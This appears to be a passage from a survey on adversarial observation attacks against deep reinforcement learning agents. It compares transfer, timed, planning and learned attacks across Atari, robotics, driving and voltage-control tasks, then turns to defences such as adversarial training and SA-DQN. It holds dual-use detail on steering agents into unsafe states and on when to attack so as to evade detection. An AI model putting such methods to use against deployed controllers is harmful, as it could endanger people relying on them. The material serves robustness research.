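| BankHeist | 1,308.4 | 56.4 |

Under attack, the Pong agent went from winning every point to losing every point. The Freeway agent, which scores by crossing a road, never scored. The reported standard deviation under attack was zero in both games, so these results didn't depend on a lucky run. The BankHeist agent kept about 4% of its score.

These attacks used a budget about four times Huang and colleagues' 0.001, and ten gradient steps instead of one. The agents also differed, so the two papers don't show how much of the extra damage came from the larger budget and how much from the additional steps. They do show that an undefended DQN can fail completely under perturbations that are hard to see.

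### Attacks computed on a different network

Huang and colleagues consider two attackers who do not have the agent's weights. Both compute perturbations on a substitute network and rely on transfer, meaning that the perturbations also work against the real agent. One substitute was trained with the same algorithm as the agent but from different starting weights, and the other was trained with a different algorithm.

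Attacks worked best when the attacker used the agent's own network. They were weaker with a substitute network that shared only the training algorithm, and weaker still when the algorithm also differed. Even then, the attacker could lower the score significantly in most games, especially with larger perturbation budgets.

Perturbations bounded in l1 transferred best. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they did nearly as much damage when the attacker computed them on an agent trained with another algorithm instead of on the target agent. This makes sense if the perturbation adds something that looks like part of the game. Any agent that has learned to follow the ball in Pong could react to a fake ball, whatever its weights.

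The test conditions were fairly favorable to the attacker because the substitute and the target agent had the same network design and image preprocessing, even when their training algorithms differed. An attacker who guesses the wrong design might do worse. The test also used few agents. With at most three per game and algorithm, there were at most six ways to pair a substitute with a target trained by the same algorithm.

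Behzadan and Munir measured transfer one decision at a time, on their own three-action version of Pong. They saved copies of a DQN at regular intervals during training and chose 100 random observations from its memory. For each observation, they looked for a perturbation that would induce a randomly chosen wrong action. They used the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the inputs that affect the output most.

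JSMA succeeded every time. The success rate of the one-step sign attack fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 training observations. Behzadan and Munir then fed the perturbed observations to a second DQN with a similar design, and more than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected it.

That figure probably overstates what an outsider could achieve, because the second network learned from the same stored experience as the first. An attacker who gathers separate experience would have a less similar substitute. Behzadan and Munir also give no value for $\varepsilon$, their limit on each perturbation, so readers can't compare it with the limits in other papers.

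### Steering an agent while it learns

In their last experiment, Behzadan and Munir ran their training-time attack, which relies on a replica of the target, on Pong. The attacker first learned a losing policy by training on the negative of the normal reward, then used JSMA to compute perturbations meant to induce that policy in the target.

The target's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked DQN, and it kept losing until the experiment ended.

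This is good evidence that a replica is enough to spoil learning, but weaker evidence that the attacker controlled what the agent learned, because an agent that learns nothing also loses at Pong. Behzadan and Munir compared the attacked agent only with an unattacked one, so random perturbations of the same size might have caused some of the decline. Inducing a policy that is easy to recognize, such as staying at the top of the screen, would have been a clearer test of control.

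### One perturbation for many states and games

Korkmaz tested whether a perturbation computed for one observation would also work on others. The attacker finds a small perturbation that changes a Double DQN agent's action in one randomly chosen state and scales it to an l2 norm at which random noise hardly affects the score. The attacker then adds it to every observation in a different episode.

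Korkmaz measured the damage on a common scale:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{normal score} - \text{worst score}}$$

The worst score is what the agent gets if it takes the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means the attack had no effect, and 1 means the agent got the worst score. The table gives averages over ten episodes. The first three columns of results use the elastic-net attack, and the fourth uses Carlini and Wagner's attack.

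| Game | New perturbation in every state | One perturbation, same game | One perturbation, other game | One perturbation, other game (Carlini–Wagner) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
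| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

With the elastic-net attack, a perturbation from a different game did far more damage than random noise in all six games. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, perturbations from a different game worked well in RoadRunner and Pong, moderately well in JamesBond, and no better than noise in the other three. So an attacker may not need access to the agent or even to its game, but success depends on the attack method and the game.

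In four of the six games, reusing one perturbation did more damage than computing a new one for every state. This happened in JamesBond because the reused perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. New perturbations pushed it towards a different action each time, and those mistakes did little harm. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the decisions that the reused perturbation changed went to a single action, and the agent got stuck in a place that almost any other action would have let it leave.

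Korkmaz's explanation is that the agents rely on "non-robust features", patterns in the image that help them choose actions but that a tiny change can create or remove. If several games contain similar patterns, agents trained on them separately could develop the same weakness. The repeated shifts towards one action support this explanation because they suggest that the network consistently treats the perturbation as a meaningful pattern.

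Random noise is an imperfect comparison, though, because it spreads over the whole screen, while the elastic-net attack changes fewer pixels by larger amounts. A few bright or dark spots might disrupt many agents even if the spots are unrelated to what any of them learned. Korkmaz could have tested this by moving the same pixel changes to random positions.

The perturbations also worked on agents with adversarial training, which exposes an agent to attacks while it learns. Korkmaz computed perturbations on ordinary Double DQN agents and applied them to agents trained with a Double DQN version of SA-DQN.

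| Target agent's game | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The Pong result does not necessarily contradict the perfect Pong score that SA-DQN agents kept under PGD. Those agents faced an attack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255, while an l2 budget lets the attacker change some pixels by more than that.

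### Control tasks in 2026

More recent work tests attacks on tasks other than Atari games. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, built a software library for running the same attacks on different agents. They tested it on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft using eight measurements, and on Highway, a driving task with 25 measurements. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked a Double DQN that controls the voltage in a simulated electricity network by adjusting devices such as batteries, capacitors and solar inverters once an hour.

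In both studies the attacker had full access to the network. The table shows results for undefended agents. SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, trains a policy alongside networks that estimate Q-values.

| Agent and task | Norm and budget | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, LunarLander | l-infinity, up to 0.05 | One-step sign attack | 0.793 of normal return |
| | | PGD | 0.848 |
| | | JSMA | 0.920 |
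| DQN, Highway | l-infinity, up to 0.05 | One-step sign attack | 0.969 |
| | | PGD | 0.989 |
| | | JSMA | 1.001 |
| SAC, LunarLander | l2, up to 0.05 | One-step attack | 0.967 |
| | | PGD | 0.590 |
| | | JSMA | 0.802 |
| Double DQN, voltage control | l-infinity, 0.1 | One-step sign attack | Reward from −7.11 to −23.34 |
| | | PGD | Reward from −7.11 to −19.96 |

Mohan and colleagues average the return over budgets from 0 to 0.05, which understates the loss at the largest budget. If the return fell linearly with the budget, an average of 0.793 would mean a 41% loss at 0.05. Even so, the LunarLander DQN did much better than the Atari agents under ten-step PGD, and the Highway DQN was hardly affected.

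An agent can score high under attack without being robust. The PPO agent on Highway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter the researchers tried as a defence. It may take the same action whatever it observes, in which case no false observation could affect it. The PPO agent on LunarLander scored above 1 under every attack, but Mohan and colleagues warn against calling this robustness. The agent played so badly to begin with that small perturbations sometimes helped.

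On LunarLander and in the voltage task, a single gradient step reduced the Q-learning agents' reward more than PGD did, although PGD is a more thorough search. For LunarLander, part of the reason may be PGD's step size of $\varepsilon/10$, which leaves a measurement short of its limit whenever the gradient for that measurement changes sign. In the voltage task, PGD could take larger steps, but it moved only 44% of the readings by the full amount, while the one-step attack moved 92%.

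But a larger perturbation is only part of the explanation. Chung and Zhang found that PGD reduced the agent's Q-values twice as much as the one-step attack and caused more unsafe voltages, with 4.5 violations per time step against 2.5 for the one-step attack and 0.5 without an attack. The one-step attack still reduced the reward more, because the reward combines voltage errors with power losses and the cost of operating the equipment.

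The voltage budget was also generous. A reading counts as a violation if it is more than 5% from the nominal voltage. If the agent receives voltages as fractions of nominal, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker make a normal reading look 10% too high or too low. An operator would probably notice that, unlike a change of one grey level in a game.

### Attacks built from recordings

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that can't see the agent's weights or gradients or send it test inputs. The attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and its own copy of the task environment. The targets were mostly PPO agents with an added safety constraint and continuous actions, so the results don't directly apply to Q-learning.

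The attacker prepares three models:

1. A substitute policy, which it trains in its copy of the environment.
2. A safety score, which learns to distinguish the states in the recordings from the states that the substitute visits. A high score marks a state that looks unlike the safe recordings.
3. A dynamics model, which learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.

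During the attack, the attacker takes 25 sign-gradient steps to search for a perturbation that would make the substitute choose an action leading to a predicted state with a high score, then sends the perturbed observation to the real agent. The dynamics model always receives the true observation, which avoids the mistake in Pattanaik and colleagues' attack on continuous actions.

For each task, the table gives the safety cost per episode at the largest l-infinity budget in the main results. For the circle and run tasks, which last up to 300 steps, the cost counts the steps in which the agent broke a safety rule, such as a boundary or a speed limit. For MetaDrive, a driving simulator with episodes of up to 1,001 steps, it counts the steps in which the car was speeding.

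| Task | l-infinity budget | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |

The attack beat random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. It did worse in the other three, all on CarRun or DroneRun at smaller budgets. Recordings of a different agent doing the same task made the attack about as damaging as recordings of the agent under attack.

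Much of this damage would not have been visible from reward alone. On MetaDrive, the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 at the largest budget. On DroneRun, the agent's average return under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the budget grew, while its safety cost rose from 9 to 256.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small robot driving around an indoor track. With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It never left the track in 5 runs with random perturbations or 20 runs without an attack. When the attacker could use the gradients of the robot's own policy, the robot left the track in all five runs. The attacker altered the robot's internal summary of the camera image and its speed and turning readings, which required access to the software. The test doesn't show that someone could achieve the same effect by placing objects in front of the camera.

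The method would need at least one change to work with a DQN. The attacker's gradient passes through the substitute's action to the dynamics model, and it would be zero almost everywhere if the substitute were a DQN. The attacker could use softmax probabilities instead, but Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Mohan and colleagues note that most researchers in this field write their own code and choose their own attacks, budgets and measures. A budget of 0.05 allows a barely noticeable change in an Atari pixel's brightness, but in LunarLander it could be a change in position, speed or angle. Fan and colleagues set their budgets in the raw units of each task, while the robot simulations in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* use normalized measurements. Even for Atari, some researchers feed the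 agent one frame and others feed it four, which changes the l2 size of the same l-infinity budget.

The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of agent. In the same 2020 paper, the value-based attack that barely affected the Walker2d agent also failed against an undefended PPO agent controlling a simulated humanoid. The agent's average reward was 5,271 without an attack and 5,495 with it. The agent might have seemed robust if tested only with this attack, but the strongest attack with the same l-infinity budget, 0.075, reduced its average reward to 884.

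Few of the studies show how much the results vary between training runs. Huang and colleagues used up to three agents per combination. Mohan and colleagues used one per task and algorithm, and varied the random seed only across test episodes, using three seeds. Chung and Zhang tested one undefended agent over 50 episodes. Averaging over more episodes measures that agent's score more precisely, but doesn't show whether another agent would be equally fragile. The 2020 paper addressed this for some of its continuous-control agents by training each type 11 times and reporting the agent with the median reward under attack.

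Percentage losses are also hard to compare because the lowest possible score differs between tasks. In Freeway, losing 100% of the score means complete failure. In Pong, an agent that falls from 21 to 0 has also lost 100% of its score, but it is only halfway to the worst result, −21. The voltage agent's reward is negative even without an attack, so Chung and Zhang could report a drop of 228%. Korkmaz's impact scale solves this problem for games by measuring how far the agent has fallen towards the worst score. However, estimating that score involves making the agent take the action with the lowest estimated Q-value in every state, and that action may not be the worst.

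Totals can also mislead when an attack ends the episode early. When Fan and colleagues increased the budget from 0.01 to 0.20 on DroneCircle, the average safety cost per step rose from 0.09 to 0.26. But the share of episodes that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%, which left the agent less time to break the rules, so the total cost per episode fell at the larger budgets.

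## Does it help the attacker to choose the moment or to plan ahead?

A worst-action attack ignores the harm that later attacks can do, which matters most when a small mistake leads into a trap. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel, with a discount factor of 0.9. At the depot it has three options:

- It can take the road and deliver at once, which is worth 10.
- It can take the towpath beside a canal and deliver one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.
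- It can cancel the delivery, which is worth 4.

On the towpath, the robot could also drive into the canal, for a reward of −20.

A worst-action attack makes the robot cancel, which leaves it with a return of 4. An attacker who plans ahead first makes it take the towpath, which by itself lowers the return by only 1, and then makes it drive into the canal. The robot's return is then 0.9 × (−20) = −18. The second mistake accounts for 0.9 × 30 = 27 of the total loss of 28.

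To plan like this, the attacker has to know where the agent's actions lead. Choosing only when to attack is easier, and researchers tried that first.

### Attacking only at important moments

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked an A3C agent playing Pong. An A3C agent learns a value estimate $V(s)$ alongside its policy, and a high value suggests the agent is about to score. Kos and Song used the one-step sign attack and compared several schedules for applying it.

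| Schedule | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| New perturbation on every frame | Attack succeeds |
| New perturbation on every tenth frame, none in between | Not very effective |
| New perturbation on every tenth frame, reused in between | As effective as a new one on every frame |
| New perturbation only when the value estimate exceeds 1.4 | Very effective |

The value-based schedule perturbed about 120 frames per game, and the schedule that attacked every tenth frame perturbed about 125, so the difference in their effects came from which frames they attacked. Reusing a perturbation saves the attacker computing time, but the attacker must still alter every frame.

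Kos and Song report the scores only in graphs. Their text gives an l-infinity budget of 0.001 for these tests, but the graphs are labelled 0.005. Their agent takes a single 42 by 42 frame as input, so these budgets correspond to l2 norms of 0.042 and 0.21.

Random noise, drawn for each pixel from between 0 and $\beta$, did little harm up to $\beta = 0.02$ but severely degraded the agent's play from 0.05. At $\beta = 0.05$, the noise has a typical l2 norm of 1.2, about six times that of the larger sign attack. The noise is never negative, so it also brightens the whole screen, which may have caused some of the damage.

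An attacker choosing when to attack would do better to measure how much the agent's choice of action matters than to rely on a high value, because the value can be high even when the next action makes no difference. In Pong, for example, once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is certain to score whatever it does.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* takes this approach. In an episode of $L$ steps, there are $2^L$ ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to try. The attacker instead computes the agent's preference for its favourite action over its least favourite:

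$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

For a DQN, $\pi$ is the softmax of the Q-values with $T = 1$. If $c(s)$ reaches a threshold, the attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's method to make the agent take its least-preferred action. The perturbation is at most 0.007 in the l-infinity norm, which allows at most 1.18 in the l2 norm for a stack of four frames.

The researchers tested DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking every step. The paper gives the rewards only in graphs, so the exact losses are not available. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most games, but not in Pong.

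The 25% figure is somewhat favourable to the attacker. The researchers tried many thresholds and reported the lowest attack rate that matched the constant attack, whereas a real attacker would have to choose a threshold in advance. The right threshold also depends on the scale of the Q-values. For Q-values of 5.0, 4.8 and 2.0, the preference is 0.51. Dividing all three by ten lowers the preference to 0.10, although the agent faces the same decision.

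The attack also adds a perturbation to the whole stack of frames at one step and removes it at the next. An attacker who can alter only incoming frames can't do this, because each altered frame stays in the stack for four decisions. If such an attacker altered every fourth frame, every observation would contain an altered frame.

An attacker may attack less often to avoid detection, but this may work only if the number of attacks is very small. If a detector flags each perturbed frame with a probability of only 5%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all 120 perturbed frames in a game is about 0.2%. Attacking a tenth of the frames would then hide the attack only if false alarms were so common that nobody acted on a single flag.

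An attacker who relies on timing alone also can't find the trap in the delivery example. The gap between the robot's best and worst actions is 6 at the depot and 30 on the towpath. An attacker who waits for a gap of at least 10 does nothing at the depot, so the robot takes the road and never reaches the canal.

### Luring the agent to a chosen state

The second attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called the enchanting attack, does plan ahead. The attacker picks a target state and tries to bring the agent there in $H$ steps. It first trains a video prediction model, which takes the current frames and a sequence of actions and predicts the resulting screen. At each step, it then does the following:

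1. Sample 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions.
2. Predict where each sequence leads and measure the l2 distance between that screen and the target.
3. Keep the best 400 sequences, sample new ones that resemble them, and repeat.
4. Compute a perturbation that induces the first action of the best sequence.
5. After the agent has acted, plan again from the new state.

Planning again at every step lets the attacker recover when the agent doesn't take the intended action.

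To create a target, the researchers saved the game, took $H$ random actions and recorded the resulting state. They then restored the saved game and ran the attack. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model was less accurate.

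The test shows that planning with a learned model can work, but the targets were not especially harmful states. The paper also doesn't report how often an agent would have come as close to the target without an attack, which could easily happen when $H$ is small. Forty steps is less than three seconds of play if the agent chooses an action every four frames.

### The best attack is a control problem

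When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own. To give the agent the lowest possible return, the attacker can solve this process using the negative of the agent's reward as its own reward, without picking a target state.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives an equation for the agent's value under the strongest attacker. For a DQN agent it becomes

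$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{s' \in B(s)} \sum_{s_{\text{next}}} p(s_{\text{next}} \mid s, a')\left[R(s, a', s_{\text{next}}) + \gamma \tilde V(s_{\text{next}})\right], \qquad a' = \arg\max_b Q(s', b)$$

This equation resembles the one for Q-values, with a minimum in place of the maximum. The attacker chooses the false observation $s'$, which determines the agent's action $a'$. The term $\tilde V(s_{\text{next}})$ includes the harm from all later attacks.

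We can solve the delivery example by working backwards, assuming that the attacker can induce every action. On the towpath, $\tilde V = \min(10, -20) = -20$. At the depot, $\tilde V = \min(10,\; 0.9 \times (-20),\; 4) = -18$. If no observation in the ball made the robot choose the towpath, we would remove the middle term and the depot's value would be 4.

Most tasks contain loops, so there is no last step to work back from. The attacker can instead start with any guess for $\tilde V$, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state. For each false observation, the two right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the rewards and probabilities are the same and the guesses enter only through the discounted term. Taking the minimum over observations can't make the difference larger than $\gamma d$.

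Each round therefore multiplies the difference by at most $\gamma$, a property called contraction. All guesses approach the only solution. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same reduction takes 459 rounds.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this attacker on a small grid with a target worth 1 and traps worth −1. The attacker could make the agent observe a neighbouring cell instead of its own. The agent easily reached the target without an attack, but repeatedly hit a trap under the optimal attack.

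The attacked agent's reported reward of minus infinity is the undiscounted total. With the discount factor of 0.9, the return can't fall below −10. The agent used tables instead of a neural network, so network errors can't explain its failure. Its policy depended on knowing exactly which cell it was in.

The equation is hard to solve directly for Atari games because the attacker would need to know the transition probabilities, and there are too many screens to list. The attacker can use reinforcement learning instead, for the same reasons that the agent does.

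### Training a network to attack

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, the attacker is a feed-forward network $g$ that perturbs a DQN's observations. The paper calls it an Adversarial Transformer Network, but it is unrelated to the transformers used in language models. One layer rescales the perturbation to fit within an l2 ball, and another clips the pixels to the valid range.

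Together, the attacker $g$ and the agent $Q$ form a single network, $Q(s + g(s))$. The researchers trained this network as a DQN with the attacker's chosen reward, changing only the weights of $g$.

The method was tested on eight Pong agents. The attacker's reward was 1 whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's end of the screen, even if the opponent returned it. Without an attack, the agents collected about 100 of these points in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they collected far more, about as many as DQNs trained from scratch for that reward.

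The l2 radius was $84 \times 84 \times 4 \times 10^{-4} = 2.82$, about 17 times the l2 budget that Huang and colleagues used. The perturbations were visible, but the researchers judged that they wouldn't interfere with a human player. The attack improved as the radius grew from 0 to 0.28. Above 2.82, the results varied more, probably because training became unstable.

The researchers also tried separating the planning from the perturbing. One of the DQNs trained for the new reward chose an action, and a one-step sign attack tried to make the attacked agent take it. Against the five agents the researchers had trained themselves, the sign attack succeeded 86% to 95% of the time, and the method did about as well as the trained attacker. Against three publicly available agents, the sign attack succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time, and the method earned much less of the new reward.

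One possible reason is that the separate planner chose actions as if the attacker could induce any of them. The combined network learned from the actions the agent took, so it could learn to plan around those it couldn't induce. The attacks weren't compared at equal strength, though. The sign attack's size setting was a tenth of the trained attacker's, a setting that a search had found induced the most actions.

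Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker to maximize the negative of the agent's reward, without using gradients from the agent. The attacker's network outputs a perturbation, which the attacker projects into the allowed set before the agent observes it. The agent acts, the attacker observes the reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the attacker's network. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for this version because a neural network only approximates the solution.

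The tests of the learned attacker used simulated robots with continuous actions, so the results don't directly apply to DQNs. On the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, the earlier Robust Sarsa attack made the robots stop moving, which left them with less than a tenth of their normal reward. The learned attacker made them run backwards, which gave them large negative rewards.

### Choosing a direction before choosing pixels

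An attacker of this kind is hard to train on images. For a standard Atari input, its network has to output 28,224 numbers at every step and work out from the rewards which of them mattered. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem with an attack called PA-AD, which splits the work between two parts:

- The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, picks a direction in which to change the agent's action probabilities. With 18 actions, this takes at most 18 numbers.
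- The actor, an ordinary search that requires no training, finds a perturbation within the budget that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.

If the agent's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the director might choose to shift probability from the first action to the third. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the director only has to choose which action to induce.

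The strongest attack is still possible under this division. The return depends on the perturbed observation only through the agent's action probabilities. If shifting probability from one action to another in some state lowers the return, shifting more of it can't raise the return. Sun and colleagues proved that one of the strongest attacks always pushes the probabilities as far as the budget allows, so the director only needs to search over directions. The proof assumes that the director finds the best directions and that the actor reaches the limit, and neither is certain with neural networks.

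Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested both learned attackers on undefended robots with continuous actions. The table compares them with Robust Sarsa and MAD, two attacks that don't learn from the results of their own perturbations. MAD looks for the observation that changes the agent's action the most. The budgets are values of $\varepsilon$, which the 2020 paper that introduced Robust Sarsa and MAD used as an l-infinity limit.

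| Robot | Budget | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

For each robot, one of the two learned attackers did the most damage, but it was not always the same one. On Hopper, PA-AD did slightly less damage than Robust Sarsa. Both learned attackers aim for the worst possible return, so at least one must have fallen short in each task. Someone evaluating an agent should therefore try both.

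### Learning from recorded attacks

He, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results for DQNs in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer, a network that weighs the earlier items in a sequence when it produces the next one. It takes the history of states, actions and perturbations and outputs the next perturbation. It uses three windows of history, the longest covering 20 steps.

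The attacker learns from 40,000 recorded episodes of simpler attacks. Two networks estimate the advantage $A$ of each recorded perturbation, which is how much better it was than the usual one in a similar state. Very large estimates are often errors, so the method replaces $A$ with $A/(1 + \lambda|A|)$. This keeps small advantages nearly unchanged and limits large ones to $1/\lambda$. During an attack, the attacker's transformer generates a perturbation to match the highest advantage it predicts for the current state. This should let it combine good perturbations from different episodes, even if no single recorded attack was good throughout.

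The l2 budget in Atari games was 1.5, which is enough to change every pixel in a stack of four frames by about two grey levels. The table shows average scores over ten runs for undefended DQNs when the attacker has full access.

| Game | No attack | Sign attack, every step | Timed by value | Timed by preference | PA-AD | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 355.8 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 57.7 | 46.4 | 6.6 |
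| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | −18.4 | −17.9 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Chopper Command | 3,555.8 | 401.3 | 770.2 | 1,180.7 | 789.4 | 408.7 |
| Seaquest | 2,385.3 | 17.4 | 89.4 | 150.4 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Qbert | 17,890.9 | 165.4 | 678.4 | 543.4 | 152.3 | 50.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1,005.4 | 123.5 | 169.8 | 210.3 | 151.3 | 59.6 |

Planning added little to the damage in several of these games. The sign attack, which does not look ahead, removed between 88% and 99% of the score in every game except Pong, where it brought the agent close to the minimum. It was about as harmful as the new attack in Pong, Chopper Command and Seaquest. The new attack was clearly more harmful in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders, although another baseline, which steers the agent with a deceptive policy, reduced the agent's score slightly further in Breakout (to 6.4) and Qbert (to 48.4).

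Preference-based timing did less damage than constant attacks in all six games. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the threshold determines how often the attacker strikes, but it suggests that the threshold needs careful tuning to match the damage of constant attacks.

He and colleagues also report that the other attacks changed the images more than theirs did, so the table probably understates how effective their attack is for perturbations of a given size.

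The differences were larger when the attacker didn't have access to the agent and trained on substitutes instead.

| Game | No attack | Sign attack | PA-AD | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 355.8 | 118.3 | 98.5 | 28.3 |
| Pong | 19.8 | 18.4 | −10.3 | −18.3 |
| Chopper Command | 3,555.8 | 2,015.5 | 893.7 | 568.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,385.3 | 290.3 | 178.5 | 80.5 |

Better planning may not explain all of this. In Pong, a baseline that uses Carlini and Wagner's method on selected frames reduced the score to −9.2, so the way an attacker computes a perturbation can also affect how well it transfers. The published black-box results for Qbert and Space Invaders also need checking. In Qbert, the average score for every attack is identical to the one with full access, and in Space Invaders only one of the DQN's average scores differs. This looks like a copying error, so the table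 above leaves out both games.

He and colleagues argue that earlier attacks were weaker because each perturbation ignored the previous ones. One reason to doubt this is that the solution to the equation for the strongest attacker depends only on the current state. If the attacker gets a fresh budget at every step and can see the full state, using information about past steps can't make the best possible attack any stronger.

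History could still help in practice. Four frames don't reveal everything in the game's memory, and a longer sequence may make training easier. He and colleagues found that performance improved as they increased the history from one window to three, which fits either explanation.

### What planning costs the attacker

| Attack | Access to the agent | Preparation | Work during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
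| Timing by value or preference | Gradients and value estimates or Q-values | Choose a threshold | Check every step, perturb some |
| Enchanting attack | Gradients | Train a video model | Sample thousands of action sequences, then compute a perturbation |
| Sequential attack | Gradients during training | Train a perturbation network on millions of frames | One pass through the network |
| Learned adversary | Ability to run the agent under attack | Train the attacker by trial and error | One pass through the network |
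| PA-AD | Full access to the policy | Train the director by trial and error | Choose a direction, then search for a perturbation |
| He and colleagues | Full access, or a substitute | Record 40,000 attacked episodes and train a transformer | One pass through the network |

Training the attacker can require a lot of data. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, the attacker gradually reduced its random exploration over the first 40 million frames, which is about a week of continuous play at 60 frames a second, though a simulator runs much faster. The attacker also trained in the same environment as the agent. Someone attacking a physical robot would need an accurate simulator, or would have to make the real robot fail many times, which its owner would probably notice.

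The recorded episodes also have to be good. He and colleagues trained their attacker on three sets of 20,000 episodes, sorted by how much the recorded attacks had reduced the reward.

| Reduction in the recorded episodes | Seaquest score under attack | Qbert score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | 359.8 | 236.9 |
| 50% to 80% | 367.4 | 379.5 |
| Less than 50%, from random perturbations | 2,325.7 | 5,020.6 |

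When the attacker learned from recordings of random perturbations, its attack barely affected the Seaquest agent, which scores 2,385 without an attack. The attacker therefore needs a fairly effective attack before it can learn a better one. Even with the best recordings in this test, the agent scored much higher than the 18.3 it scored in the main comparison, which used 40,000 episodes. He and colleagues don't explain the gap.

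Once trained, these attackers can be fast. The attack by He and colleagues took 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation in Pong, compared with 5.3 for their sign attack and 13.4 for the preference-timed attack. The enchanting attack would have much more trouble keeping up with a live game because it has to predict the outcomes of thousands of action sequences before every decision.

A trained attacker also has to retrain its perturbation network if the owner updates the DQN, while an attacker who computes a new gradient at every step only needs a copy of the new weights.

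## Can an agent be made to keep its choice inside the ball?

A robust agent would take the same action at every observation in the ball around the true state, or at least lose little reward when its action changes. Researchers have tried to build such agents by changing how the agents learn and how they choose actions after training. Only some of these defences come with a proof of robustness.

### Adversarial training

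The simplest defence, adversarial training, is to attack the agent while it learns so that it gets used to false observations. This is a standard defence for image classifiers, and Behzadan and Munir tried it on DQN agents. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, their method raised an attacked Pong agent's score from −21 to −5, still far from the maximum of 21.

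Even that gain disappeared under a stronger attack. The 2020 paper trained DQN agents while attacking half of all frames, then tested them against ten-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 1/255. The Pong agent scored −21, the same as an undefended agent. It also played worse without an attack, averaging only 10.1. In BankHeist, the adversarially trained agent scored 9.4 under attack, compared with 56.4 for the undefended agent.

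One likely reason is that reinforcement learning has no fixed correct answers. A classifier trained on attacked pictures still learns from each picture's true label, whereas a DQN computes its learning target from its own Q-values. An attack that makes the DQN play badly also keeps it from experiencing good play. The problem also occurs with PPO. When the researchers attacked every training step of a PPO agent controlling the one-legged Hopper robot, its average reward without any attack was 6.1, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

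### SA-DQN

The same paper's alternative, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For each state $s$ in a training batch, with $a^*$ as the agent's action at $s$, the penalty is

$$\max\left\{\max_{s' \in B(s)}\,\max_{a \ne a^*}\left[Q(s',a) - Q(s',a^*)\right],\; -c\right\}$$

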